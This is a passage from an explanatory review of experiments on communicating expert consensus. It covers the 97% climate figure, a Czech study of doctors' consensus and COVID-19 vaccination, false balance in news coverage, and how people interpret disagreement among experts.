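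High agreement can come from either accuracy or bias. One reader might think that no climate scientist is biased and that each is right 97% of the time. Another might think that 90% of them would endorse human-caused climate change regardless of the evidence, and that the other 10% are right 70% of the time. If humans are changing the climate, both readers should expect 97% agreement, because 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.97. If humans are not, the first should expect 3% and the second 93%. One scientist's endorsement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.97/0.03, or about 32, for the first reader. For the second it is 0.97/0.93, or about 1.04, so the endorsement is almost no evidence. A figure of 97% fits both views of the scientists equally well, so each reader can take it as confirming her own.

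To see which inferences people draw, the researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans. Their main analysis used the 847 in the control group, who were told nothing about climate scientists except the percentages. Participants imagined that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that human-caused climate change is real. For each percentage, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be real, and how skilled and how biased the scientists on each side were.

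Belief in human-caused climate change rose by an average of 0.24 points for each extra percentage point of agreement. The perceived skill of scientists who accept it rose by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11, so many people seem to have taken agreement as a sign of both skill and bias. Ratings of dissenting scientists rose by 0.11 points on each trait. Republicans considered the dissenters credible and Democrats did not, but both groups' ratings changed in broadly similar ways as agreement increased.

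That slope explains much of why the effects in other experiments are small. At 0.24 points per percentage point, someone who corrected her estimate from 85% to 97% would gain about 3 points of belief. Belief scores in the 63-country experiment had a standard deviation of roughly 24 points, so a 3-point gain is a d of about 0.12. The samples and questions differ, so the match with the 27-country results is only approximate, but it suggests that people can take the new figure seriously and still change their belief very little.

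Orchinik and colleagues estimated that 45% of the effect of agreement on belief came from changes in how people saw the scientists, mostly in how skilled people thought they were. In two further American samples, the shares were 40% and 9%. These mediation estimates have the same weakness as those in the gateway debate, because the researchers varied the percentage of scientists said to agree but not what people concluded about the scientists from it.

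They tested this more directly by giving the rest of the sample two short texts before the same questions. A paragraph on the long history of climate science raised the perceived skill of the scientists who accept human-caused climate change by 2 points, and belief in it by 2.4 points. That is about as much as 10 extra percentage points of agreement would add. A paragraph on how scientific institutions limit bias had no clear effect on belief, and neither text did much to reduce perceived bias. People may find it easier to believe that scientists are competent than that they are honest. PsyPost's *Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States* describes another study in which several short interventions all failed to increase trust in scientists.

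In the paper, 54% of participants lowered their belief in human-caused climate change when hypothetical agreement rose from 97% to 99%. Some may have found 99% too good to be true, but random variation could explain most of these drops. At the average slope, two extra points of agreement should add only half a point of belief, and people do not place a slider that precisely when they move it several times. If their answers varied at random by a few points, close to half of participants would lower their belief rating at this step even if nobody found the figure suspicious.

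Around a quarter of participants lowered their belief between 50% and 99% agreement, although the average rise over that range should be about 12 points. Random variation is a less convincing explanation for a fall over such a wide range. People whose belief fell from one level to the next also tended to lower their opinion of the skill of the scientists who accept climate change. Changes in how participants saw the traits of accepting and dissenting scientists explained 12% of the variation in how much belief changed from one level to the next, compared with 7% for a model based on demographics, politics and general trust in university scientists, so most of the variation remains unexplained.

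### Backlash and polarisation

People can resent a message without believing its claim any less. Psychologists call this resentment "reactance", the resistance people feel when they think someone is pressing them to change their mind.

Ma, Dixon and Hmielowski (2019) found no reactance to a consensus message overall, but some among people who doubt that climate change exists, especially Republicans. *Exposure to Scientific Consensus Does Not Cause Psychological Reactance* (2019) reports an attempt to replicate this in a large national sample and disputes the finding. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*. They considered reactance among conservatives possible, but found no evidence across the experiments that the messages backfire.

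The 27-country experiment supports the same conclusion. Participants on the political right raised their estimates of agreement slightly more than those on the left, again because they started lower. The averages would miss the reaction of angry readers who left the survey, but slightly fewer people quit right after reading a climate message (267 and 296 in the two groups) than after reading about dentists (368). The 63-country experiment could detect a backlash, and it found some. Frightening messages about the climate reduced policy support among conservatives, and eight of the 11 interventions reduced the number of trees conservatives planted. The consensus message had neither effect. It increased tree planting among liberals, but this was the only increase in 22 such comparisons and could well be chance.

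A message can help everyone and still polarise them by widening the gap between left and right. According to Većkalov and colleagues, a left-leaning person who starts with an estimate of 75% is likely to raise it more than a right-leaning person who starts with the same estimate. The right caught up as a group only because more of its members had large errors to correct. The researchers call the message non-polarising on the basis of these estimates, but did not report whether politics changed its effect on people's own beliefs. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues did test this, and found no significant difference between liberals and conservatives in how any of the 11 interventions affected belief.

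A general backlash against the 97% message therefore looks unlikely. The evidence against a backlash is weaker for individuals, because average belief can rise while a minority's belief falls. The quarter of Orchinik's participants who lowered their belief as agreement increased may be such a minority, and they do not seem to belong to one party. But they were responding to a series of imaginary percentages, which invites comparisons that someone reading one figure in a newspaper would not make.

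### How long the effects last

People remember the figure for at least a while. Većkalov and colleagues cite experiments in which estimates of scientific agreement were still higher days or weeks after a single message. Logemann and colleagues also reported high estimates a week after people saw only the pie chart.

It is less clear that changes in belief last. Deryugina and Shurchkov could no longer detect a change after six months. If an initial effect of 0.06 fell by half, researchers would need about 17,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the remainder. A follow-up of ordinary size, with a few hundred participants, cannot distinguish an effect that disappeared from one that fell by half.

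Repeating the message might help, but Većkalov and colleagues expect smaller gains each time, because people who already know the figure have less to correct. Consistent with this, the message changed estimates less in their study among people who said they had heard it before. They also cite evidence that a second exposure helped people who reported seeing conflicting claims about the climate after the first. For these people, repetition may do more to restore an estimate that has fallen than to raise it further.

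## Czech doctors and COVID-19 vaccination

Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, gave Czech adults a message about doctors' consensus on the vaccines and tracked who got vaccinated over almost nine months. The message raised vaccination by about 4 percentage points. Experiments on consensus messages about climate change mostly measure survey answers, so this is unusually direct evidence that telling people how many experts agree can change what they do. But it comes from one experiment, and similar messages in other countries have often changed only people's estimates of what experts think.

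### What doctors thought and what the public assumed

Every doctor in the Czech Republic must belong to the Czech Medical Chamber. In February 2021, the chamber sent a short survey to the 70% of its members whom it contacts electronically, and 9,650 of them (24%) answered. Of these, 89% trusted the approved COVID-19 vaccines, 9% did not know and 2% did not trust them. Ninety percent had been vaccinated or planned to be, and 95% would recommend vaccination to healthy patients.

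The survey had a response rate of 24%, so it could have overstated support if doctors who liked the vaccines were more likely to respond. Views were similar among doctors of different ages, sexes and levels of experience, but that does not rule out this bias, because supporters could have been overrepresented in every group. Better evidence of support came later in 2021, when 88% of Czech doctors had been vaccinated although no law required it.

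The public expected much less agreement. A broadly representative sample of 2,101 adults guessed, on average, that 61% of doctors trusted the vaccines and 57% wanted one themselves. The most common answer to both questions was 50%, and about nine in ten people guessed too low. The average guesses were too low by around 30 percentage points, about as large an error as Americans made about climate scientists in the 2015 gateway experiment.

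### The correction and its effect

On 15 March 2021, after everyone had made these guesses, the researchers showed a random half of the sample three charts of how many doctors in the chamber's survey trusted the vaccines, how many wanted to be vaccinated and how many would recommend vaccination to patients. The other half saw nothing about the survey. The researchers then questioned the same people in 11 more waves until the end of November. Only 9% of the sample had received a dose when the experiment began, and many people had to wait until the summer to become eligible. Between 76% and 92% of participants answered each later wave, with similar dropout in both groups.

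| Outcome | Time of measurement | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of doctors who trust the vaccines | Two weeks later | +5 |
| Estimated share of doctors who want to be vaccinated | Two weeks later | +6 |
| People who intend to get vaccinated | Two weeks later | +3 |
| People with at least one dose, planned analysis | July to November | +3.5 |
| People with at least one dose, alternative analysis | July to November | +4.4 |

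The two estimates for vaccination differ because the groups were not quite equal at the start. By chance, people in the message group were slightly less likely to be vaccinated already and gave lower estimates of doctors' trust in the vaccines. The planned analysis did not adjust for these differences. The alternative analysis adjusted for both, which a statistical procedure had selected. The published p-values imply 95% intervals of roughly 0.4 to 6.6 points for the planned analysis and 1.3 to 7.5 for the alternative. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the message had an effect, but it measured the size of the effect imprecisely.

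An effect of 4 percentage points means one more vaccinated person for every 25 who saw the charts. Since 70 to 75% of the control group got vaccinated, it also means 13 to 16% fewer unvaccinated people. The effect is only about 0.09 in Cohen's d, close to the 0.10 by which the climate message raised belief in a human cause in the 27-country study. A shift of this size matters more when the outcome is protection against a dangerous disease than when it is a rating on a seven-point scale.

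The rise in vaccination was surprisingly large, given that people's estimates of doctors' views rose by only 5 or 6 points, less than a fifth of the original error. If the message worked only through these estimates, each point of correction must have raised vaccination by about 0.7 points. People may have forgotten the figure within two weeks but remembered that doctors approved of the vaccines. The true effect on vaccination could also be near the bottom of its interval. The increase was concentrated among people who had underestimated doctors' support, as one would expect if the correction caused it. But Bartoš and colleagues call this comparison tentative, because they made many such comparisons and the differences between subgroups were not always significant.

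### How long the effect lasted

The gap between the groups grew as more people became eligible, reached 4 to 5 points in July and stayed at about that size until November. During those months the Czech government campaigned for vaccination and tightened restrictions on unvaccinated people, and in November the country had one of the world's highest death rates from COVID-19. The control group still did not catch up, so the message did more than persuade people to get vaccinated a few weeks earlier.

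Vaccination can't be undone, so a stable gap in vaccination rates does not show that people still believed or remembered the message. The researchers asked participants about doctors' views only once after the correction, two weeks later. In September and November, people in the message group were also about 4 percentage points more likely to want a booster dose. This suggests a lasting change in attitude, although people who have had one dose may be more willing to have another, regardless of what first persuaded them.

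### How the researchers checked reported vaccination

All the vaccination figures are self-reported. People who had seen the charts might have felt pressure to say they were vaccinated, so the researchers checked the answers in two ways. In one check, a different survey company asked the same people about their vaccination status two weeks after the last wave, in a questionnaire that looked unrelated. Of the 1,672 people who answered both surveys, only two, one from each group, said they were vaccinated in the first and denied it in the second.

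The researchers also asked the 1,414 people who reported a dose in the last wave to copy details from their official vaccination certificate, such as the technical name of the vaccine type. Of these, 96% said they had the certificate with them, and independent raters judged that more than 94% of those who said so had really looked at it. The rates were almost the same in both groups. Someone could have given both companies the same false answer, but would have struggled to supply these details. False reports are therefore unlikely to explain the effect.

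### Other vaccines and genetically modified food

An earlier American experiment, reported in *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* (van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach, 2015), recruited 206 adults online. A control group of 43 saw no chart. The rest saw a pie chart showing that 90% of medical scientists agree that vaccines are safe, that parents should be required to vaccinate their children, or both. People who saw a chart estimated the consensus at 90% on average, against 84% in the control group. They also believed less strongly that vaccines cause autism (2.15 against 3.07 on a seven-point scale) and supported vaccines more (6.2 against 5.7). The experiment did not measure behaviour.

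The paper also reports a significant reduction in concern about vaccine risks, but the published averages and standard errors do not support this. If there were no real effect, a difference this large would still occur about 13% of the time. The effects on the autism belief (d = 0.55) and on support (d = 0.44) are several times larger than the average effect on belief in later pooled experiments. The control group had only 43 people, so chance could easily have exaggerated them.

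Two larger experiments in Poland found no such benefit. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* (Czarnek and Kossowska, 2024) first reports a survey of 699 people, in which perceived consensus and belief that COVID-19 vaccines work had a correlation of 0.69. In an experiment with 612 other people in December 2021, telling participants that 97% of medical scientists consider the vaccines safe raised perceived consensus by 9 or 10 points more than a message about dental hygiene did. A week later, the difference was about 6 points. The message had no consistent effect on worry, belief in the vaccines or support for vaccine policies. In June 2022, an experiment with 1,051 people tested a message that the vaccines were both safe and effective. It raised perceived consensus by about 10 points but did not improve attitudes or increase intentions to get a first dose or a booster.

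Timing may explain part of the contrast with the Czech result. The Czech message reached people before most of them could get a vaccine, while unvaccinated Poles had been able to get one for months. In June 2022, before the message, unvaccinated Polish participants rated their intention to have a first dose at an average of 1.55 on a scale from 1 to 5, so few can have been undecided. Czarnek and Kossowska suggest that consensus messages work better before people have formed firm opinions. They cite *COVID-19 vaccine sceptics are persuaded by pro-vaccine expert consensus messaging*, in which Białek, Meyers and colleagues found that such messages improved attitudes among unvaccinated people. Part of that evidence came from a Polish sample questioned soon after vaccines became available.

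A German experiment is harder to reconcile with this explanation. In *Expert Consensus Messaging as a Lever Against Vaccination Misinformation*, Kause and Schmid (2025) used a fictitious vaccine against an invented disease, so participants could not already have a settled opinion about it. They predicted that a consensus message would make misinformation less convincing and increase the intention to get vaccinated, but the results from 1,020 participants did not confirm either prediction. The expected pattern appeared only among people who correctly answered a question checking whether they had taken in the message. The researchers had not planned that analysis, and attentive readers may differ from others in ways that also affect their answers. But the study was designed to detect effects of d = 0.35, so it could easily have missed one as small as the Czech effect.

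Consensus messages about genetically modified food have had more success, at least at changing stated beliefs, as the New Zealand and Spanish experiments found. But someone who accepts that a food is safe may still not buy it.

### Whether behaviour changes in other countries

As of October 2026, no one seems to have directly replicated the Czech experiment in another country. The closest comparison is *Medical Expert Endorsement Fails to Reduce Vaccine Hesitancy in U.K. Residents* (Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues, 2023), which followed 2,247 people from April to June 2021. Half read up to six messages, about ten days apart, that answered common worries about the vaccines, such as how quickly companies had developed them. Each message said that "the majority of experts agrees" with the answer and then gave supporting information. The control group read no messages.

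Among the 812 people who completed the study and had been offered a vaccine, 61.7% of the message group and 59.6% of the control group reported getting one. The difference was not significant, and the messages did not change intentions or beliefs. In a similar experiment in Italy, answers endorsed by experts increased intentions more than the same answers endorsed by ordinary survey respondents. The British experiment should have found a larger effect, because its control group received neither the answers nor the endorsement.

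| Experiment | Perceived consensus | Attitudes or intentions | Reported vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, van der Linden and colleagues | +6 points | Improved | Not measured |
| Czech Republic, Bartoš and colleagues | +5 to 6 points | Intention +3 points | +3.5 to 4.4 points |
| United Kingdom, Panizza and colleagues | Not reported | No clear change | +2.1 points, not significant |
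| Poland, Czarnek and Kossowska | +9 to 10 points | No consistent change | Not measured |

The British result is consistent with the Czech one. If the 812 people were split about equally between the groups, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −5 to +9 points. The observed gap is about as probable under a true effect of 4 points as under no effect. The messages also differed. Czech participants had guessed, on average, that about 60% of doctors trusted the vaccines, and they learned that about 90% did. Most of them would have learned nothing from being told that a majority of doctors agreed.

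### What makes vaccination different from climate change

A consensus message plausibly has more influence on a decision like vaccination than on support for a policy like a carbon tax. Vaccination mainly requires one or two appointments and much of the benefit goes to the person vaccinated, whereas someone who supports a carbon tax cannot introduce it alone. No experiment here isolates this difference. The Polish experiment of June 2022 comes closest because it measured both support for vaccine policies and people's own intentions, and neither changed. The American experiment combined the two in a single score, so it is unclear which one the message affected.

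People also know doctors personally, but they rarely know climate scientists. The Czech charts described doctors across the country, but participants could reasonably infer that their own doctor probably trusted the vaccines too. Czarnek and Kossowska suggest that agreement among practising doctors may persuade people more than agreement among medical scientists, but they did not test this. *Can Personal Access to Medical Expertise Overcome Vaccine Hesitancy?* (Anderson, Diris and colleagues, 2026) used Dutch medical school admission lotteries to study the effect of having a doctor in the family. Older people who gained a doctor in the family through the lotteries were more likely to get a recommended second COVID-19 booster. Because the lotteries were random, this is good evidence that personal access to a doctor matters. But a doctor in the family can also answer questions and remind people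 to make an appointment, so the result does not show that a consensus message is more effective when it concerns someone's own doctor.

The Czech message also reported whether doctors intended to get vaccinated themselves. This could reassure people who suspect doctors of bias, because a doctor who gets vaccinated accepts any risk personally, while one who recommends a vaccine may only be following official advice. Bartoš and colleagues cite a related experiment in which messages mentioning vaccinated colleagues made health workers about 3 percentage points more likely to register for vaccination. However, those messages described the behaviour of colleagues, not of experts whom laypeople rely on. In the Czech experiment, everyone in the message group saw all three charts, so the results cannot show whether doctors' own plans mattered more than their trust in the vaccines or their advice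 to patients. Researchers could test this by showing each chart to a separate group.

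## Experts who disagree in public: balanced news and contradictory health advice

The Czech charts showed what doctors thought without quoting any doctor who opposed the vaccines. News reports often do quote one, because journalists usually present someone from each side of a dispute. When nearly all experts agree, this habit produces false balance, which is coverage that gives the two sides similar space. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that it is entirely natural.

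On other questions, experts really are divided, and quoting both sides is accurate. A reader who cannot judge the science may see much the same article either way, although the two situations call for different responses.

### Two comments beside an exact count

Dixon, Clarke and colleagues found that people who read balanced articles about vaccines and autism perceived more disagreement among experts than people who read one-sided articles. But these readers had little other information, so it was reasonable for them to rely on the article. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, addressed this limitation by telling all participants exactly how the experts had answered.

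Koehler used real answers from a panel of prominent American economists. Each of his 402 participants saw one of four statements and the percentages of economists who agreed with it, were uncertain or disagreed. About half also read a comment from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed, and knew that he had picked one from each side.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that two random economists give the same answer |
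|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason why American wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

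*The last column is the sum of the squares of the three shares.*

Participants rated how much the economists agreed, estimated the chance in the last column, and predicted how many of 20 further economists would accept the statement. Koehler combined the three answers and found that people who had read the comments perceived clearly less agreement on the first two statements and about the same amount on the other two. They were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough on the first two to guide government policy.

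The effect was not significant for the prediction about 20 more economists, which people could make from the table (93% of 20 is about 19). The comments may therefore have changed people's general impression more than their understanding of the numbers. Three earlier experiments in the same paper, with about 800 people in total, are consistent with this. Participants saw how many critics had given a film good, mixed or bad reviews, and estimated its average score on a website. When participants also read the best and worst reviews, their estimates for well-reviewed films were only 2 to 5 points lower out of 100. But in the one experiment that also asked how much the critics agreed in general, reading those two reviews lowered ratings of agreement by more than a standard deviation. The wording may explain some of that drop, since the question was about "the reviews" and these participants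 had just read two that contradicted each other.

The answers about the economists may also not all have been mistakes. People who lowered their ratings of agreement were wrong to do so, because two comments cannot change how many economists agree. But whether the economists agree enough to guide policy depends partly on how good the objections are. The economist who opposed the carbon tax argued that no sufficient tax was feasible worldwide, and a reader could reasonably take that into account.

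### Why a balanced pair says little about the split

Suppose a reader thinks experts are equally likely to be divided 97 to 3 or 60 to 40 on some question. If a reporter picked two experts at random, the two would disagree about 6% of the time in the first case and 48% of the time in the second. A reader who saw two randomly chosen experts disagree should therefore put the chance of a 60 to 40 split at 89%. But a reporter who deliberately looks for one expert from each side will find them in both cases, so the reader should still consider the two splits equally likely.

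People seem to find this correction difficult. Koehler cites an experiment in which people who watched an interview with a cruel prison guard thought worse of prison guards in general, even if they knew the interviewer had chosen him for his unusual cruelty. Koehler's participants may have made the same mistake with the dissenting economist. He also suggests that two opposing comments could pull estimates towards an even split, or that any conflict makes people less confident in their judgments.

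Alternatively, uninformative comments may weaken the effect of the numbers beside them. Koehler thought this less likely, because two typical film reviews did not reduce accuracy as much as two opposing ones. But the people who read typical reviews did not differ significantly from either of the other groups, so his experiments do not rule out this explanation.

### Small amounts of dissent

Very little dissent may be enough to affect public opinion. *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reports a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans that varied how much scientists were said to disagree about an environmental problem. Even a small sceptical minority made people doubt that the problem existed and reduced support for dealing with it. Support was highest among people who read nothing about the scientific debate.

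Aklin and Urpelainen concluded that people assume a very high consensus unless they hear otherwise. This may be true of problems that nobody has disputed in public, but it does not fit climate change, where Americans in the gateway experiments initially estimated that around two thirds of scientists agreed. Perhaps the people who read nothing about the debate did not think about scientists at all, and any mention of sceptics raised a doubt that had not occurred to them. If so, a consensus message can also raise doubt, because a reader who learns that 97% of scientists agree also learns that 3% do not. For climate change, the benefit seems to outweigh this effect, since the message slightly raises belief on average.

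### Telling the audience where most experts stand

Many media researchers recommend "weight-of-evidence" reporting, in which a journalist quotes both sides but also says which one most experts support. The BBC and the American broadcaster NPR have adopted similar guidelines. Imundo and Rapp tested the idea in three experiments on climate change (*When fairness is flawed*, 2022). Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, even when the mainstream view appeared beside it, and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. People who then read a statement about the weight of the evidence showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs and estimates rose.

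This seems to contradict Koehler, whose participants had exact percentages and still misjudged the consensus. The order of presentation probably does not explain the difference, because putting the table before or after the comments made no detectable difference to perceived agreement in his experiment. The two papers answer different questions. Suppose a reader believes that 70% of experts agree. A figure of 97% might raise her estimate to 92%, but only to 85% if two opposing comments accompany it. Koehler's comparison would show a loss of 7 points caused by the comments, while a comparison with her original estimate would show a gain of 15. A weight-of-evidence statement can therefore keep readers from ending up worse informed even when opposing comments weaken the figure's effect.

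A television producer could instead invite more guests from the side with more support. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested this in three laboratory experiments with 887 people, nearly all of them students in Germany. Participants learned about an invented disease and a recommended vaccine against it, then watched a mock debate with either three advocates and three opponents of vaccination or five advocates and one opponent. In every experiment, the debate made people less favourable to the vaccine and less willing to have it. The 5 to 1 ratio did not reliably reduce these effects, even when all the guests spoke. About four in five participants in the second and third experiments correctly remembered how many advocates there were, so most had noticed the ratio.

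These viewers were not necessarily careless. A producer chooses the guests, so five advocates in a studio do not show how many experts support a vaccine. In the experiment where everyone spoke, the researchers also divided the same arguments among more people, so viewers heard no additional reasons. The result is a problem for producers who hope to convey the balance of expert opinion through the number of guests on each side, but it does not show that people ignore numbers that do describe expert opinion.

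Schmid and colleagues had more success with forewarning, a short text that explained false balance before the debate. In both experiments that tested it, forewarning reduced the damage to people's intentions and to their confidence in the vaccine. In one, it also reduced the damage to their general attitudes. A rebuttal by an advocate helped more. After allowing for the other treatments, the rebuttal accounted for 6 to 15% of the variation in how much people's answers changed on each measure, while forewarning accounted for less than 4%.

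A newer experiment casts some doubt on forewarning. Han, Snook and Day (2026), in *Fore! Does forewarning inoculate people against the false balance effect?*, told 307 people that nearly 90% of experts consider body language an unreliable sign of lying. Most participants believed it was reliable. When people saw the figure with three comments from each side, they perceived less consensus and were less supportive of policies based on it, as in Koehler's study. Warning them about the "fake debate" strategy made little difference. But the five groups had only about 60 people each, so the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the German experiments. It also measured how people judged the consensus, whereas Schmid and colleagues measured attitudes to a vaccine.

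### How people explain a real dispute

When experts really are divided, a layperson has to decide why. If she thinks one side is incompetent, she has reason to look for better experts, but they may not help if the question is very hard.

In *Public perceptions of expert disagreement* (2017), Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues asked Americans why experts disagree about forecasts on topics such as terrorism, health and the economy. People who had less education or said they knew little about a topic were the most likely to blame incompetence. Those who said they knew more tended to suspect financial or ideological bias. The most educated and cognitively able were the most likely to blame the complexity and randomness of the world.

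Thomm, Hentschke and Bromme (2015) asked highly educated Germans about disputes between individual scientists over medicine and climate change. Participants mainly blamed the research process and the complexity of the topic, followed by the scientists' motives. They suspected motives more when one scientist worked in industry and the other at a university. Thomm, Barzilai and Bromme (2017) found that Israeli students attributed disputes in biology to complexity and research methods, and disputes in history to complexity and the historians' motives and backgrounds.

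| Explanation | Who favoured it | What it implies if true |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Less educated Americans; Americans who said they knew little about the topic | Trust the more competent expert, if you can identify her |
| Bias or self-interest | Americans who said they knew the topic well; more educated Finns | Discount experts who gain from one answer |
| Difficulty of the question | The most educated Americans; less educated Finns; German and Israeli participants | Be less sure of either answer, but not of the experts' honesty |
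| Differences in method | German participants; Israeli students, for biology | Find out which method suits the question |

Education does not consistently predict how people explain scientific disputes. In a Finnish study of disputes over food additives, more educated people suspected self-interest, while less educated people blamed the difficulty of obtaining scientific knowledge. *Why do scientists disagree?* (Dieckmann and Johnson, 2019) describes this study and reports an American survey on dietary salt, dark matter and nanotechnology, in which education did not predict which explanation people preferred. Respondents who distrusted scientists considered every explanation more likely. Someone who blames a dispute on bias may therefore be expressing a general opinion of scientists and not a judgment about that dispute.

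Dieckmann and Johnson also tested 30 possible reasons on 605 Americans and found that people's answers formed three groups. One combined self-interest with personal values, another covered complexity and uncertainty, and the third combined differences in research methods with differences in competence. To a scientist, methods and competence are very different, because two competent researchers can choose different methods, and their disagreement may help them discover what affects the result. If many laypeople do not separate the two, a scientist who explains that "the studies used different methods" may leave some of them thinking that one study was badly done. In a further test, Dieckmann and Johnson found that attitudes and worldviews, such as political ideology, predicted people's explanations better than their knowledge and skills did.

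Laypeople and experts can also disagree about how much bias there is in a field. *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* compares the views of 3,367 climate scientists, climate policy experts, astrophysicists and members of the public. Climate experts saw less disagreement in their field, and less influence from personal and institutional bias, than the public did. The experts know the field better, but they also have an interest in defending it, so the gap does not prove that the public is wrong.

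Some causes of a dispute are hard for an outsider to see. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* traces which studies researchers cited in reviews of low-fat diets for people with heart disease. The researchers seem to have disagreed because they cited different studies, not because they interpreted the same studies differently. The paper mentions a similar pattern in salt research, where supporters and opponents of restriction formed two almost separate literatures. In such a case, a patient would gain little from asking more experts in either camp, because they would mostly repeat the same studies. She would do better to find someone who had examined the evidence cited by both camps.

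### Contradictory health advice

Most people encounter scientific disagreement in advice about food and health, as when one report recommends red wine or coffee and the next warns against it. The communication researcher Rebekah Nagler has studied whether these contradictions also damage trust in advice that nobody seriously disputes.

Nagler's *Adverse Outcomes Associated With Media Exposure to Contradictory Nutrition Messages* (2014) draws on survey answers from 631 American adults. People who had heard more contradictory information about foods such as wine, fish and coffee were more confused about what to eat. Confused people were more likely to believe that scientists keep changing their minds, a belief Nagler treats as part of a "backlash" against nutrition advice. Confusion and backlash were also associated with more doubt about uncontroversial recommendations, such as exercising and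 eating fruit and vegetables.

Like the later links of the gateway belief model, this chain is weak because it rests on correlations. Someone who already dislikes health advice may notice and remember contradictions better than someone who follows it. Nagler, Vogel and colleagues (2022) therefore ran a longitudinal experiment with a broad sample of Americans. They randomly assigned people to health news with or without conflicting information, and later showed them messages about unrelated behaviours on which experts agree. People who had seen the conflicting information were less receptive to the later messages. This is much better evidence that contradictions cause the damage and that the damage spreads to other topics. However, the experiment does not show that people changed their behaviour, for example by eating fewer vegetables.

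The pandemic made exposure to conflicting health advice very common. In a national survey from April 2020, Nagler and colleagues found that most Americans had recently heard conflicting information about COVID-19 from health experts or politicians. A dispute between two virologists is a different kind of evidence from a dispute between a virologist and a politician, but a person who hears both in the same week may not distinguish between them.

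### Disagreement compared with a numerical range

In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed the experiments and found that the effects depend on the type of uncertainty. Disagreement among experts or conflicting evidence, which they call consensus uncertainty, usually had negative effects, for example on credibility or belief. Error ranges and probabilities, which they call technical uncertainty, had positive effects or none.

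Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. They found that a numerical range slightly reduced trust in the figure it accompanied, and that a vague verbal statement that the figure was uncertain reduced trust more.

Experts can give the same numbers as a range or as conflicting estimates. One engineer might say that a dam will last between 40 and 60 years, or one might say 40 and another 60. Smithson (1999) compared situations of this kind and found that people preferred sources who agreed on a vague answer to sources who gave precise but conflicting ones, and trusted them more. This preference is partly justified. The engineer who gives a range may be right, but at least one of the two who give precise figures must be wrong, and neither acknowledged that possibility. Their disagreement therefore shows overconfidence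 as well as uncertainty about the dam.

Admitting uncertainty early can also help preserve trust and willingness to follow advice when later information contradicts it. Batteux and colleagues (2022) showed 328 British adults a government announcement that presented the effectiveness of a COVID-19 vaccine as either certain or uncertain, then gave them information that conflicted with it. People who had read the certain version lost more trust in the government and became less willing to get vaccinated, by about a third of a standard deviation on each measure.

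### When a dispute should lower confidence

People are right to lose some confidence in a claim when they learn that many qualified experts reject it. A nearly even vote also suggests that the question is hard, as in Romeijn and Atkinson's model. The reader who assumed that economists agreed about the minimum wage should become much less sure after seeing the panel's answers. But someone who already knew that 93% of them support the statement on carbon taxes should not become less sure that they agree just because she meets one of the other 7%.

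The reason for the dissent matters too. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* distinguishes valid reasons for disagreeing, such as different types of expertise, from indefensible ones, such as payment by a company whose profits depend on the answer. If a company would pay a scientist to deny that its product is harmful whether or not it is, his denial is equally likely either way (a likelihood ratio of 1) and should not change anyone's mind. But an accusation of bias is much easier for a layperson to make than to check, and people can use it to dismiss any expert they dislike.

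Doubt that spreads to undisputed advice is harder to judge. Someone who stops believing that exercise is healthy because nutritionists disagree about coffee seems to be making a mistake, since the evidence for exercise is mostly separate. But advice on coffee and advice on vegetables may rest partly on the same methods, such as surveys of what people say they have eaten. If a dispute about coffee shows that these surveys are unreliable, some doubt about vegetables is reasonable. The right amount of doubt depends on how much the undisputed advice relies on the unreliable method and how much other evidence supports it. Most newspaper readers do not have this information, so a small loss of confidence is easier to defend than a complete one.

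### Disagreement as a reason to trust experts

The philosopher Finnur Dellsén (2018) argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that disagreement among experts on some questions can give a layperson more reason to trust them on the questions where they agree. Experts who followed a leader or a fashion would be likely to agree about everything. Open disagreement suggests that they think for themselves, so their agreement on another question is less likely to come from conformity. His argument does not apply to a sceptic who disputes the consensus claim itself.

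This argument applies to the woman below the dam. Before she hears from five engineers, she gives the dam even odds of being sound. She also thinks it equally likely that the engineers judge it independently or that four of them copy the fifth. Each judgment is right 70% of the time. If all five call the dam sound, she should put the probability that it is sound at 74%, only slightly above the 70% she would reach after hearing from one engineer. Because copying always produces a unanimous verdict, she should also lower the probability that they judged independently from 50% to 15%.

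She then hears the same five engineers arguing about when to replace the spillway gates. Suppose independent engineers would argue about this 60% of the time and copiers only 10% of the time, whatever the state of the dam. The argument raises the probability that they are independent from 15% to 51%, and the probability that the dam is sound from 74% to 84%. The second probability rises only because she now has more reason to trust the five verdicts.

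This gain disappears if the argument also makes the engineers look less competent. If she lowers her estimate of their accuracy from 70% to 60%, the probability that the dam is sound falls to 70%, below where it was before she heard them argue. A dispute on another question can therefore make a consensus more or less credible, depending on whether she learns more from it about the experts' independence or about their mistakes. Dellsén's argument should be most persuasive to people who mainly worry that scientists all follow one another. Such people probably exist, since Orchinik and colleagues found that the more climate scientists agreed, the more biased participants thought they were.

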